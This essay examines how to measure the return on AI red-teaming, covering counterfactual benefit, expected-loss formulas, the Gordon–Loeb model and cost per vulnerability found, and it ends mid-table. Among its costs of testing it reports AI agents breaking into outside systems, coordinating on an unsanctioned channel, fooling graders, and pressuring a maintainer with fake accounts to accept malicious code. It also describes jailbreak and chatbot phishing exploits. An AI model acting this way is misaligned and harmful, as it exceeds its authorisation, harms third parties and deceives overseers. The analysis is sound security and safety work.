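# Measuring the Return on Red-Teaming When the Benefit Is Incidents That Never Occur

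## What red-teaming is and why its benefit leaves no record

Red-teaming is organised testing in which people or programs attack a system as an adversary would, to find flaws before others do. The US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, 2024). Computer security teams then adopted the practice, breaking into their own organisation's networks to rehearse a data theft or an attack on infrastructure. AI developers now use the term for attempts to make a model produce harmful or false output, or to make an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending email) misuse its powers. OpenAI has run such tests with outsiders since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External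 Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

The accounts show how much red-teaming costs. Gillespie and colleagues remark in passing that red teams in computer security might pay for themselves, but that is much harder to establish than the cost. Adobe's security staff concede in *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, updated in February 2026, that for many people in their position the value of red-teaming "remains elusive" to measure.

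### Benchmarks, penetration tests and bug bounties

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its strength is that every model faces the same questions. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks for generative AI score single questions and answers, and that a static test can miss vulnerabilities that appear only once people use the system. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft's AI red team similarly write that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, while a red team can find new ones. In one operation, the team bypassed a language model's safety training and connected the model to speech software to see whether the combination could run a spoken scam from start to finish.

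The two activities have begun to overlap. Red-teamers increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, and use it to rank systems as they would a benchmark score. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that this rate is only an estimate. It depends on which attacks the testers tried and what the judge counted as success, so one system can have a lower rate than another without being safer.

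In a penetration test, authorised testers look for ways past the security features of a particular application or network. Red-teaming is usually broader. In its glossary entry for *red team*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists demonstrating what works for the defenders in an operational environment as one of the aims, so a red team may also test whether anyone notices the intrusion. AI red-teaming is broader still. Microsoft's AI red team also plays ordinary users who cause a failure by accident, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot.

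A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, usually in products already in use. The firm does not choose who looks for flaws, or when. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti earned over $50,000 in bounties by testing AI customer-service chatbots for a few weekends. One weakness was in a feature that emails the customer a transcript of the chat. He used a forged sender address and a typed instruction to get a chatbot to send what was in effect a phishing email from the trusted address of the company using it.

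These boundaries are not firm. Gillespie and colleagues call the relation between AI red-teaming and related practices unsettled, and *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) treats red-teaming and bug bounties as complementary forms of scrutiny at different points in a system's life. Anyone measuring the return on red-teaming must therefore first establish which of these activities the money paid for.

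### Vulnerability, finding, incident, loss

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone cause harm. In an AI model, it can also be a way to make the model break its own rules. A finding is a tester's report that a vulnerability exists, and it may prove valid, false or a duplicate. An incident happens in actual use, outside a planned test, when someone breaches or misuses a system or the system does harm. The loss is what the incident costs.

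A valid finding does not always prevent an incident, as a case from ordinary software shows. In May 2025 a researcher from the Vietnamese telecoms firm Viettel demonstrated a break-in to SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. The finding earned the researcher $100,000. Microsoft released patches on 8 July. About ten days later security firms noticed attacks on SharePoint servers, and around 100 organisations were targeted over one weekend. According to the Reuters timeline in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025), the July patch had not fully closed the flaw. *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation*, by Eye Security, which found more than 400 compromised servers, instead attributes the attacks to known flaws on servers whose owners had not installed an available patch.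 On either account, a valid finding made two months earlier did not prevent the attacks.

Attackers found a flaw in an AI agent at Meta before the company did. Meta's AI-assisted support tool for Instagram could send a password-reset link to users who had lost access to their accounts, but the system did not check that the email address a person supplied belonged to the account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, reports that the company discovered the problem on 31 May 2026, when outsiders were already exploiting it, and disabled the tool the same day. Meta says that the tool itself worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. If so, testers who probed only the language model could easily have missed it, which is the reason Bullwinkel and colleagues give for attacking whole systems.

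Even the size of that incident is uncertain. this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. SecurityWeek notes that the true number of victims could be smaller, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the rightful owners. To turn a count of accounts into a loss, someone still has to put a price on them and decide whether to include harm to users or only the cost to the company.

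### The return formula and the history that never happens

Consider a firm that runs an AI customer-service agent. Without red-teaming it faces a 10% chance each year of a serious incident, and such an incident would cost it $8 million. It spends $250,000 a year on red-teaming, which may cut the chance to 6%. The figures are illustrative. The usual formula for the return is:

Return on investment = (benefit − cost) ÷ cost

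The cost is $250,000, and the benefit is the losses avoided. If the testing works as hoped, the expected annual loss (the yearly chance of an incident multiplied by the loss it would cause) falls from $800,000 to $480,000. The benefit is then $320,000 and the return is 28%. If the testing changes nothing, the benefit is zero and the return is minus 100%. The invoices would be the same in both cases, and the test reports quite possibly would be too.

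The benefit of red-teaming is the difference between two histories of the same firm in the same year, one with the testing and one without it. Only one of them happens, so there can be no record of the other, the counterfactual.

Out of a hundred such years, assuming the testing works and never causes an incident itself, about 90 would have had no incident anyway. In about six, an incident occurs despite the testing. In the remaining four, the testing prevents an incident and saves $8 million. The saving averages $320,000 a year, but in any actual year the firm saves either nothing or $8 million. To the firm, the four years in which the testing prevented an incident look just like the 90 in which it made no difference.

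Medicine can address this problem with randomized trials. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial that randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or standard care. After three years, 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. The results under standard care indicate what would have happened to the other patients without the new treatment. A firm with one agent has no such comparison group. Schwartz and colleagues advise evaluators to work out with the people affected, before they begin, what might happen without the evaluation. This is sensible and puts the assumption in writing, but the result is still an estimate.

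### What a quiet year can mean

Suppose the firm tests for a year and sees no serious incident. At least five explanations fit:

- The testing worked. The red team found a flaw, the firm fixed it, and an attacker who would have used it failed.
- Another defence worked, for instance a limit on what the agent can send, or a fraud check further down the line.
- Nobody attacked.
- The firm was lucky. Attackers came and the flaw was there, but they did not hit on it.
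- An incident happened and nobody noticed.

The last of these is a real possibility. The Instagram breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, according to a Maine filing reported by Gizmodo, so for about six weeks Meta would have seen nothing wrong with the tool. At the credit bureau Equifax, attackers who got in through a web server with out-of-date software went undetected for 76 days, according to Fortune (2018), and took data on more than 148 million people. Accounts closed during those 76 days would not have shown the breach, which later led to a settlement of up to $425 million with the US Federal Trade Commission, according to the Belfer Center.

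In this example, a quiet year should count only slightly in favour of the testing. The probability of a year without an incident is 0.94 if the testing works and 0.90 if it does nothing. By Bayes' rule, a quiet year multiplies the odds that the testing works by 0.94/0.90, or about 1.04, so a manager who began at even odds would move from 50% to about 51%. Five quiet years in a row, if the years are independent, multiply the odds by about 1.24 and bring the manager to 55%. That is very little evidence for $1.25 million of testing, because the firm would have a 59% chance of five quiet years even if the testing did nothing.

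Poor detection weakens the evidence further. If the firm notices only half of its serious incidents, the two probabilities become 0.97 and 0.95, and a year in which it notices none multiplies the odds by just 1.02.

A year with an incident is stronger evidence than a quiet year. One incident multiplies the odds that the testing works by 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, enough to offset nearly twelve quiet years. Yet a firm whose testing works as well as it hoped still has a 6% chance of an incident every year, and about a 27% chance of at least one in five years. A board that cancels the programme after the first incident may be cancelling one that works. It would take unreasonably long to tell from a single firm's record whether its testing works, which is one reason to look at many firms together.

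### The chain from test to avoided loss

Nobody can observe avoided losses, so people use proxy measures, which are observable things that come earlier and stand in for those losses. Three of them concern the testing work, and each covers one of the steps by which testing prevents losses. Cost per vulnerability is total spending on testing divided by the number of distinct, valid vulnerabilities found. Time to discovery is the working time testers need to find a vulnerability of a stated kind. Remediation velocity is how quickly and completely a firm fixes vulnerabilities once it knows of them.

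| Link | What has to hold | What people measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test to finding | Testers come upon a real vulnerability | Cost per vulnerability; time to discovery; attack success rate |
| Finding to fix | The product's owners repair it fully and in time | Remediation velocity |
| Fix to attack forestalled | An attacker would have used that flaw, and has no other easy way in | Incident rates compared with those of peers, which also reflect every other defence |
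| Attack forestalled to loss avoided | The attack would have cost something | Nothing directly; firms estimate the loss |

Red-teaming prevents an incident only if every link in the chain holds. In the example, a fall from 10% to 6% means that the whole chain must hold for two in every five of the incidents that would otherwise occur. In the SharePoint case, the first link was strong but the second failed, either because Microsoft's patch was inadequate or because owners had not installed it. A red team does not control that second link. At Microsoft, as Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies.

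The hardest step to observe is whether a fix prevented an attack. *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?*, by the security vendor Expel, reports that red teams concentrate on cloud systems more heavily than attackers do; cloud infrastructure accounted for only 2.5% of the incidents Expel recorded. A red team that reports many cloud findings will look productive on a simple count but may prevent few attacks. Even when the team looks in the right place, the attacks it prevents are hard to observe. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal of security work as raising the cost of a successful attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. Success then often means that an attacker gives up or goes elsewhere, and the defending firm may never hear of it.

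Some of red-teaming's value may come from decisions rather than repairs. A firm that reads its red team's report and decides not to let the agent send email to strangers has changed its exposure without repairing anything. If the findings lead to neither repairs nor decisions, the programme comes close to what some critics, according to Gillespie and colleagues, call "security theater".

There are four main views on how to evaluate red-teaming when its benefit leaves no record. The first is to estimate the value of the losses avoided, using explicit estimates of the probability and cost of an incident. The second is to measure the testing itself, through cost per vulnerability, time to discovery and speed of remediation, and to accept that these metrics don't measure the losses avoided. The third is to compare the incident rates of firms that test with those of similar firms that don't. The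 fourth is to judge red-teaming by the decisions it changes, without asking for a return figure.

Much of the disagreement is about two questions. The first is whether fixing a flaw prevents an incident or the attacker just uses the next flaw. If fixes don't prevent incidents, good figures for the testing work show only that the testers did a lot of work. The second is whether testing can be used to estimate the probability of a rare, very large loss. A firm that wants to price the losses avoided needs a source for its 10% and 6%, and those who would do without a return figure doubt that testing can supply those numbers.

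## The case for pricing the losses avoided

A firm that pays $250,000 a year for red-teaming has implicitly put a value on the incidents it hopes to avoid. In the example of the customer-service agent, a serious incident would cost $8 million, so the testing pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by at least 3.125 percentage points ($250,000 / $8 million). A manager who approves or rejects the budget on financial grounds is estimating whether the reduction is that large. If the manager states the estimate as a range, colleagues can dispute it.

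Decision analysis consultant Douglas Hubbard and security executive Richard Seiersen make this case in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016). They define measurement as a reduction in uncertainty, based on observation and expressed in numbers, so a wide range can still be a measurement, though a poor one. They object to the common practice of rating risks high, medium or low on a coloured grid. Two managers can agree that a risk is "high" when one means a 5% chance and the other means 50%, and neither can compare "high" with the price of a test.

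A firm therefore cannot avoid valuing the harm. How well it can do so depends much more on the inputs than on the method.

### Expected annual loss and return on security investment

Expected annual loss is an old tool. US government guidance recommended it for data-processing centres in 1979. Return on security investment applies the ordinary return formula to it:

Return on security investment = (expected annual loss × share of it removed − cost) ÷ cost

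In the running example, red-teaming removes 40% of an $800,000 expected loss, hence the return of 28%. Small changes in the assumptions move the result a long way:

| Chance before testing | Chance after testing | Benefit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | $320,000 | 28% |
| 10% | 8% | $160,000 | −36% |
| 20% | 12% | $640,000 | 156% |

The cost is the same in every row. The testers remove 40% of the risk in both the first row and the last, but the firm in the last row started with twice the risk. A red team can therefore raise its apparent return just by persuading the board that the starting chance of an incident is high.

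A break-even calculation is less sensitive to this, because the firm only needs to know whether testing lowers the chance of an incident by more than 3.125 percentage points. If the chance starts at 10%, testing must prevent at least 31% of incidents. The firm can solve for the other inputs in the same way. If testing removes 40% of the risk, it breaks even at a starting chance of about 7.8%. If testing lowers the chance from 10% to 6%, it breaks even when an incident would cost $6.25 million.

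Sometimes this calculation settles the matter. If an incident would cost only $2 million, the testing would have to lower its chance by 12.5 percentage points to break even, which is impossible when the chance is 10%. If an incident would cost $100 million, a reduction of a quarter of a point is enough, and few people who think the testing works at all would doubt that it achieves this. The calculation leaves doubt only for costs between these two, as in the running example.

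A percentage return can also mislead a firm comparing two measures, because the one with the higher return may leave the firm with less money. Suppose a $100,000 fraud check would lower the chance of an incident by two points, saving $160,000 for a return of 60%. Red-teaming has a return of only 28%, but it leaves the firm $70,000 better off, compared with $60,000 for the fraud check. A firm that can afford either but can do only one should choose red-teaming.

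### Ranges in place of single figures

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the best-known method for replacing these single figures with ranges. Jack Jones, a security executive, devised it in the 2000s, and the standards body The Open Group publishes it. An analyst using FAIR breaks the risk into parts that are easier to estimate than the whole. The frequency of incidents is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the share that succeed. The size of the loss is the firm's direct loss plus any further losses from the reactions of customers, regulators and others.

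For the customer-service agent, an analyst might expect about 40 serious attempts a year and a success rate of 0.25%, which gives 0.1 incidents a year, or roughly the 10% chance assumed so far. Breaking the figure up shows where red-teaming can help. Testers can gather some evidence about the share of attempts that would succeed, but none about how many attackers will try. (FAIR's own name for the success rate is "vulnerability", which elsewhere means a flaw.)

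The analyst then gives each input a range. A computer program draws one value from each range, multiplies them and records the result, repeating this thousands of times. In a simple version with three uncertain inputs, the starting chance is between 5% and 15%, testing removes between 0% and 80% of the risk, and the loss is between $2 million and $14 million. Every value in a range is equally likely, and the inputs are independent. The midpoints are the figures used before, so the average return is still 28%.

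Yet the testing fails to cover its cost in about 51% of the draws. The return ranges from minus 100% to 572%, and a few draws in which all three inputs are high pull the average up. A manager could report this same estimate as "28%" or as "slightly worse than even odds of breaking even." The second description is more useful to a board, and a single-figure calculation cannot produce it.

The obvious objection is that the program multiplies guesses, and that running thousands of draws makes them look more reliable than they are. Hubbard and Seiersen reply that people can learn to estimate. They train estimators on questions with known answers until about nine in ten of each person's "90% ranges" contain the right answer. This probably reduces overconfidence, but it is less reassuring for red-teaming, because an estimator who says that testing removes between 0% and 80% of the risk never finds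 out the true figure. The person best placed to give that range is also often the head of the red team, whose budget depends on it.

Ranges do let the firm calculate how much it is worth paying to reduce the uncertainty, as Hubbard and Seiersen recommend. Suppose the firm is sure of the 10% and the $8 million, and unsure only about the share of risk removed, which could be anything from 0% to 80%. The testing then loses money in 39% of cases. Averaged over all cases, going ahead when it should not costs the firm about $49,000 a year. That is the most the firm should pay each year to learn exactly what its testing achieves, and any real study would be worth less because it would leave some doubt. For a programme of this size, an elaborate effort to measure the return could easily cost more than the answer is worth.

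### How much to spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

A return figure describes the budget a firm already has. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published a model of how large the budget should be. Let *v* be the chance of a breach before any extra spending, *L* the loss it would cause, and *S*(*z*) the chance that remains after the firm spends *z*. The firm chooses *z* to make this as large as possible:

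Net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*)] × *L* − *z*

A firm should keep spending until the next dollar saves only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of functions relating security spending to the probability of a breach, the best spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. With an expected loss of $800,000, the ceiling is about $294,000.

The ceiling follows from an assumption about diminishing returns, namely that each further dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The proof is short:

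1. Let *s* be the share of the original risk that remains at the best spend, *z*\*. The remaining expected loss is then *s* × *vL*.
2. The last dollar saves one dollar, so it removes a proportion 1/(*s* × *vL*) of what remains.
3. Every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion. Adding these proportional cuts up over the whole spend gives ln(1/*s*) ≥ *z*\*/(*s* × *vL*), and so *z*\* ≤ *vL* × *s* ln(1/*s*).
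4. The quantity *s* ln(1/*s*) is never greater than 1/*e*, a value it reaches when *s* is itself 1/*e*.

The model also gives separate returns for the whole budget and for the next dollar. Suppose that each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, and that the first $250,000 removes 40%. Net savings then peak at a budget of about $240,000, and the last dollar of the firm's $250,000 saves 98 cents. If the board doubles the budget because it sees a 28% return, the chance of an incident falls from 6% to 3.6%. The second $250,000 saves $192,000, a return of minus 23%.

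The $294,000 ceiling depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The firm makes one decision for one period, knows the loss, and cares only about the average outcome. A company that would go bankrupt from an $8 million loss may sensibly spend more than the ceiling. The model also assumes that attackers do not adapt when the firm improves its defences. The ceiling applies to all new spending against that breach, so the $294,000 has to pay for better logging, fraud checks and other defences as well as red-teaming.

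The ceiling does not hold for some shapes of *S*. In 2006, Jan Willemson published counterexamples, including functions for which the best spend is half the expected loss and, under altered assumptions, nearly all of it. For example, if a $700,000 redesign removes an $800,000 expected loss, and spending less removes none of it, the firm gains $100,000 by spending 87.5% of the expected loss. Red-teaming can work somewhat like this, because a programme may achieve little until the firm has hired a team and given it a test environment, and it achieves nothing if no money remains for repairs.

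A budget below the ceiling isn't necessarily justified either. The firm's $250,000 is under the $294,000 ceiling in every version of the example where the expected loss is $800,000, including the one in which testing lowers the chance of an incident only to 8% and the return is minus 36%. The Gordon–Loeb result is useful for checking very large requests, but it doesn't show that a smaller request is worth funding.

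### The full cost of testing

So far, the cost has been treated as a single invoice. A fair calculation includes everything the firm gives up because of the testing: staff, computing, repairs, delay and any harm the tests do. Several of these fall on other departments' budgets, so a red team that reports its own return will tend to leave them out.

Computing can now cost more than staff. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assigned two staff members to the investigation, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, joined them. Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue.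 Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) reports that the three used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. They were investigating an incident rather than red-teaming, but anyone who tests agents at scale also has to read long records of what the agents did. The credits alone would exceed the running example's annual budget.

Checking that nothing else went wrong can also be a large job. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. This scan missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass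 had flagged (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which was useful to know but would not add to a count of vulnerabilities found.

Fixing a model can mean throwing away training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model had learned to fool its graders. In April the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that had to be fixed. Ordinary monitoring, rather than a red team, seems to have prompted both steps, but a red team that finds a fault in how a model was trained could lead to similar work.

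A cost, like a benefit, counts only if it would not have occurred without the testing. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this is not a cost of the summer's incidents, because the effort began in April, before the company found any of them. Similarly, if the firm in the example would have repaired a flaw next year anyway, the testing has only brought the cost forward.

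Suppose the $250,000 in the example pays for the testers and their computing. Engineers then spend $60,000 worth of time on repairs, and the agent's next version comes out two weeks late, which costs $30,000 in profit. The total cost rises to $340,000 while the benefit stays at $320,000, so the return falls from 28% to minus 6%. These added figures are also illustrative, but the original margin was only $70,000, and few firms could be sure that repairs and delay would cost less than that.

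### Harm done by the tests

Tests can also cause incidents. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to break into a simulated network. It had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to see what a real attacker could do with the models. In 10 of the 122 runs recorded in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, but AISI (2026) calls the incident serious.

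The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the aftermath was more disruptive. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and several of its teams worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute could resume most of its evaluations only around the beginning of October. The earlier tests therefore kept it from running some others for about two months.

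In another case, the tests reached a real victim. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for OpenAI, told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. OpenAI (2026) reports that a model broke into the real site, apparently through a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them there. Irregular paused the evaluations and began an audit.

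Smaller incidents also use up staff time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, so Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. Some of the incidents happened in ordinary internal use, and a firm should not count those as a cost of testing.

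An expected cost for such incidents belongs in the formula:

Net benefit = losses avoided − cost of testing − (chance that testing causes an incident × its cost)

In the running example, the margin is $70,000 before the extra repairs and delay. If an incident caused by testing would also cost $8 million, a yearly chance of 0.875% would remove the margin. If it would cost $1 million, the chance would have to reach 7%. The AISI figure of 10 runs in 122 does not show how likely or costly such an incident would be, because the institute had deliberately removed safeguards and no harm resulted. Those runs also tested how well a model can attack, whereas many red-team exercises treat the model as the target and give it no access to outside systems. The expected loss from incidents caused by testing matters most when the tests involve agents with real tools. A firm can reduce it by isolating the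 test environment, but this adds to the cost of testing.

An incident caused by a test may also have some value. AISI's testers had not expected behaviour so extensive and severe, according to Muncaster, and they learned of it before it did any damage. A full estimate of the return on testing would include the value of whatever people then did differently, although a changed decision is even harder to price than an avoided breach.

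### Where the loss figure comes from

The $8 million has had less scrutiny than the 10% and the 6%, and many firms would take such a number from a survey. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2025 put the global average cost of a breach at $4.44 million. Using that figure instead of $8 million lowers the benefit in the example to about $178,000 and the return to minus 29%.

Individual losses can differ widely from an average of this kind. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation analysed a commercial database of incidents and found that data breaches cost nearly $6 million on average, while the median was about $170,000. A few very expensive breaches account for the difference. The average is the right figure for an expected loss, because the firm is protecting itself against the expensive cases too, but it is hard to estimate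 reliably from a survey. If one breach in a hundred costs $400 million and the rest cost $200,000 each, the true average is about $4.2 million. A survey of 100 breaches has a 37% chance of including no $400 million breach, in which case its average would be $200,000.

Errors in survey answers make this worse. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research pointed out that a single reply can greatly change the estimate when researchers scale a survey up to a whole population. If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that reply adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. Respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero, so the errors do not cancel out.

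Even a sound average from breach surveys may describe the wrong event, because the surveys deal mainly with stolen records. A chatbot that sends phishing emails from its owner's address, or promises refunds the firm does not owe, may expose no records. A firm will usually do better to build its figure from parts it can check: the hours its staff would spend on the response, the revenue it would lose if it switched the agent off for a week, its legal fees, and the refunds it would have to pay. This gives a usable range for a moderate incident. For very large, rare incidents, which may dominate the average, the parts are as uncertain as the total.

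### Losses that fall on other people

All the figures so far are losses to the firm. Other people bear part of the harm, and the firm pays for it only if a court, a regulator or a contract makes it. After the hack of Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and for complete records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither as of 27 July 2026. Delangue was not suing OpenAI either (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). The $100 million is a demand rather than a measured loss, but it shows how much OpenAI's bill for the incident depends on negotiation, even though the damage to Hugging Face is the same whatever OpenAI pays.

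Suppose an incident with the customer-service agent would cost the firm $8 million and leave its customers with another $4 million in unrecovered losses. Spending $250,000 on testing that lowers the chance of an incident from 10% to 6% would then save the firm and its customers an expected $480,000, a 92% return. The firm's own return would still be 28%. Counting customers' losses can also change whether the testing is worth funding. If it lowers the chance only to 8%, the firm loses money on it, but the firm and its customers together would break even if the customers' losses were $4.5 million instead of $4 million.

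Some losses count differently for the firm and for society. A fine is a loss to the firm but revenue for the government, so it belongs only in the firm's calculation. If better defences send an attacker to a competitor, the firm avoids a loss but the public doesn't. When a test breaks into a stranger's website, the stranger may bear a cost that doesn't appear in the tester's budget.

Anyone who quotes a return therefore has to say whose losses it counts. A firm that counts only its own will use the $8 million and, on the Gordon–Loeb assumptions, spend no more than $294,000. If it also counted its customers' $4 million, the ceiling would rise to about $441,000.

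## Measuring the testing work by cost per vulnerability found

A firm can observe what its red team finds, even though it cannot observe the losses that testing avoids. Reports arrive within days or weeks, and engineers can check them. The team also has some control over the result, because better testers and tools find more flaws for the same money. The firm can compare two ways of testing, such as hiring specialists and renting AI agents, without first agreeing on what a breach would cost.

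Suppose the red team in the running example finds 50 distinct, valid vulnerabilities in a year. Dividing its $250,000 budget by 50 gives a cost of $5,000 per vulnerability, which the firm can calculate from its own records. The estimated benefit of $320,000 works out to $6,400 per vulnerability, but that figure depends on the assumed fall in the chance of an incident. At $5,000 per vulnerability, the testing pays for itself only if the average vulnerability it removes had at least a 1 in 1,600 chance of causing the $8 million incident that year.

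### Reports, bugs and vulnerabilities

The clearest public figures come from AI searches of software code, a narrower job than red-teaming. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 searched the code of the Firefox browser for two weeks, and the company sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) states that all 112 described real bugs. Only 22 were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity. The cost per vulnerability was therefore about five times the cost per bug, and the cost per high-severity vulnerability was eight times the cost per bug.

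Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, write the calculation as:

Cost per vulnerability = (cost of producing reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that prove to be vulnerabilities)

If an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 reports from the Firefox search would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. Anthropic did not publish the cost of running the model, but if it was between $5,000 and $20,000, it would add $227 to $909 per vulnerability. These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements, but they show that a firm which counts only its computing bill could be leaving out most of the cost.

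In May 2026 the developers of curl, a file-transfer program installed on billions of devices, received a report, produced with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the project's security team spent some hours on the list and accepted one, of low severity. In November another Anthropic service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that the suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about. By then the project had also raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. A stricter bar raises the cost per vulnerability even when neither the software nor the scanner has changed.

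The count should also exclude duplicates. If two testers on a firm's payroll find the same flaw, the firm should count it once, even though it paid for both testers' work. A bug bounty pays only for the first valid report, so outside researchers go unpaid for duplicates and fruitless searches. That makes bounties look cheaper than an in-house team, even if the total effort behind each flaw is the same.

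### What one OpenBSD flaw cost

In 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over the internet's standard connection protocol. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found it cost under $50. It was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings. The price of a flaw depends on what one divides by:

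| Divisor | Cost |
|---|---|
| The successful run alone | under $50 |
| Each reported finding, if there were 24 to 48 | at most $417 to $833 |
| Each vulnerability, if one finding in five qualifies, as with Firefox | at most about $2,100 to $4,200 |
| The 27-year-old flaw, if nothing else found has any value | under $20,000 |

Pesoli and colleagues calculated the second row, and the third is only an illustration. The $50 figure is the least useful for planning because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anyone who wanted to find the flaw had to pay for the other runs as well.

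These figures exclude staff time and the cost of the outside specialists Anthropic hired to check reports before sending them on. They also depend on the price of the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced access to Mythos Preview for selected organisations, lists a price of $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), five times the price of Opus 4.6. The count also includes unrepaired flaws. When Anthropic published the OpenBSD figures, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

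### The next vulnerability costs more than the average one

A firm deciding whether to extend a search needs to know the marginal cost, which is the cost of finding the next vulnerability. Suppose the red team's first $100,000 finds 35 flaws, the next $100,000 finds 12 and the last $50,000 finds three. The average is $5,000 per flaw, but the last three cost nearly $17,000 each. Cutting the final $50,000 would lower the average to about $4,300 and leave three more flaws in the product. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm those three flaws could do, but a manager who only minimises the average would make the cut regardless.

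curl's experience fits this pattern. Other AI tools had prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before the Mythos Preview scan, which turned up about 20 bugs. Stenberg thinks this natural, since the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. Skilled labour ran into the same difficulty. In June a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits finished a full week on curl's code and left a list of 22 issues. A week later the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

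However, curl still had vulnerabilities left to find. By November, the curl project had confirmed 81 in 2026, as many more researchers searched the code with better models. The marginal cost of finding a vulnerability rises when the same team keeps using the same tools, but new tools can lower it again.

### Agents' running costs and the bounties for the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of running AI agents with what bug bounty programmes had paid for the same flaws. The researchers rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws, with bounties from $10 to $30,485, and gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. In the detection task, an agent had to find a flaw without a hint and write an attack that used it. The attack counted if it worked on the current version of the software and failed after the researchers patched a specific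 flaw.

| Agent | Running cost | Flaws found, of 40 | Bounties for those flaws | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
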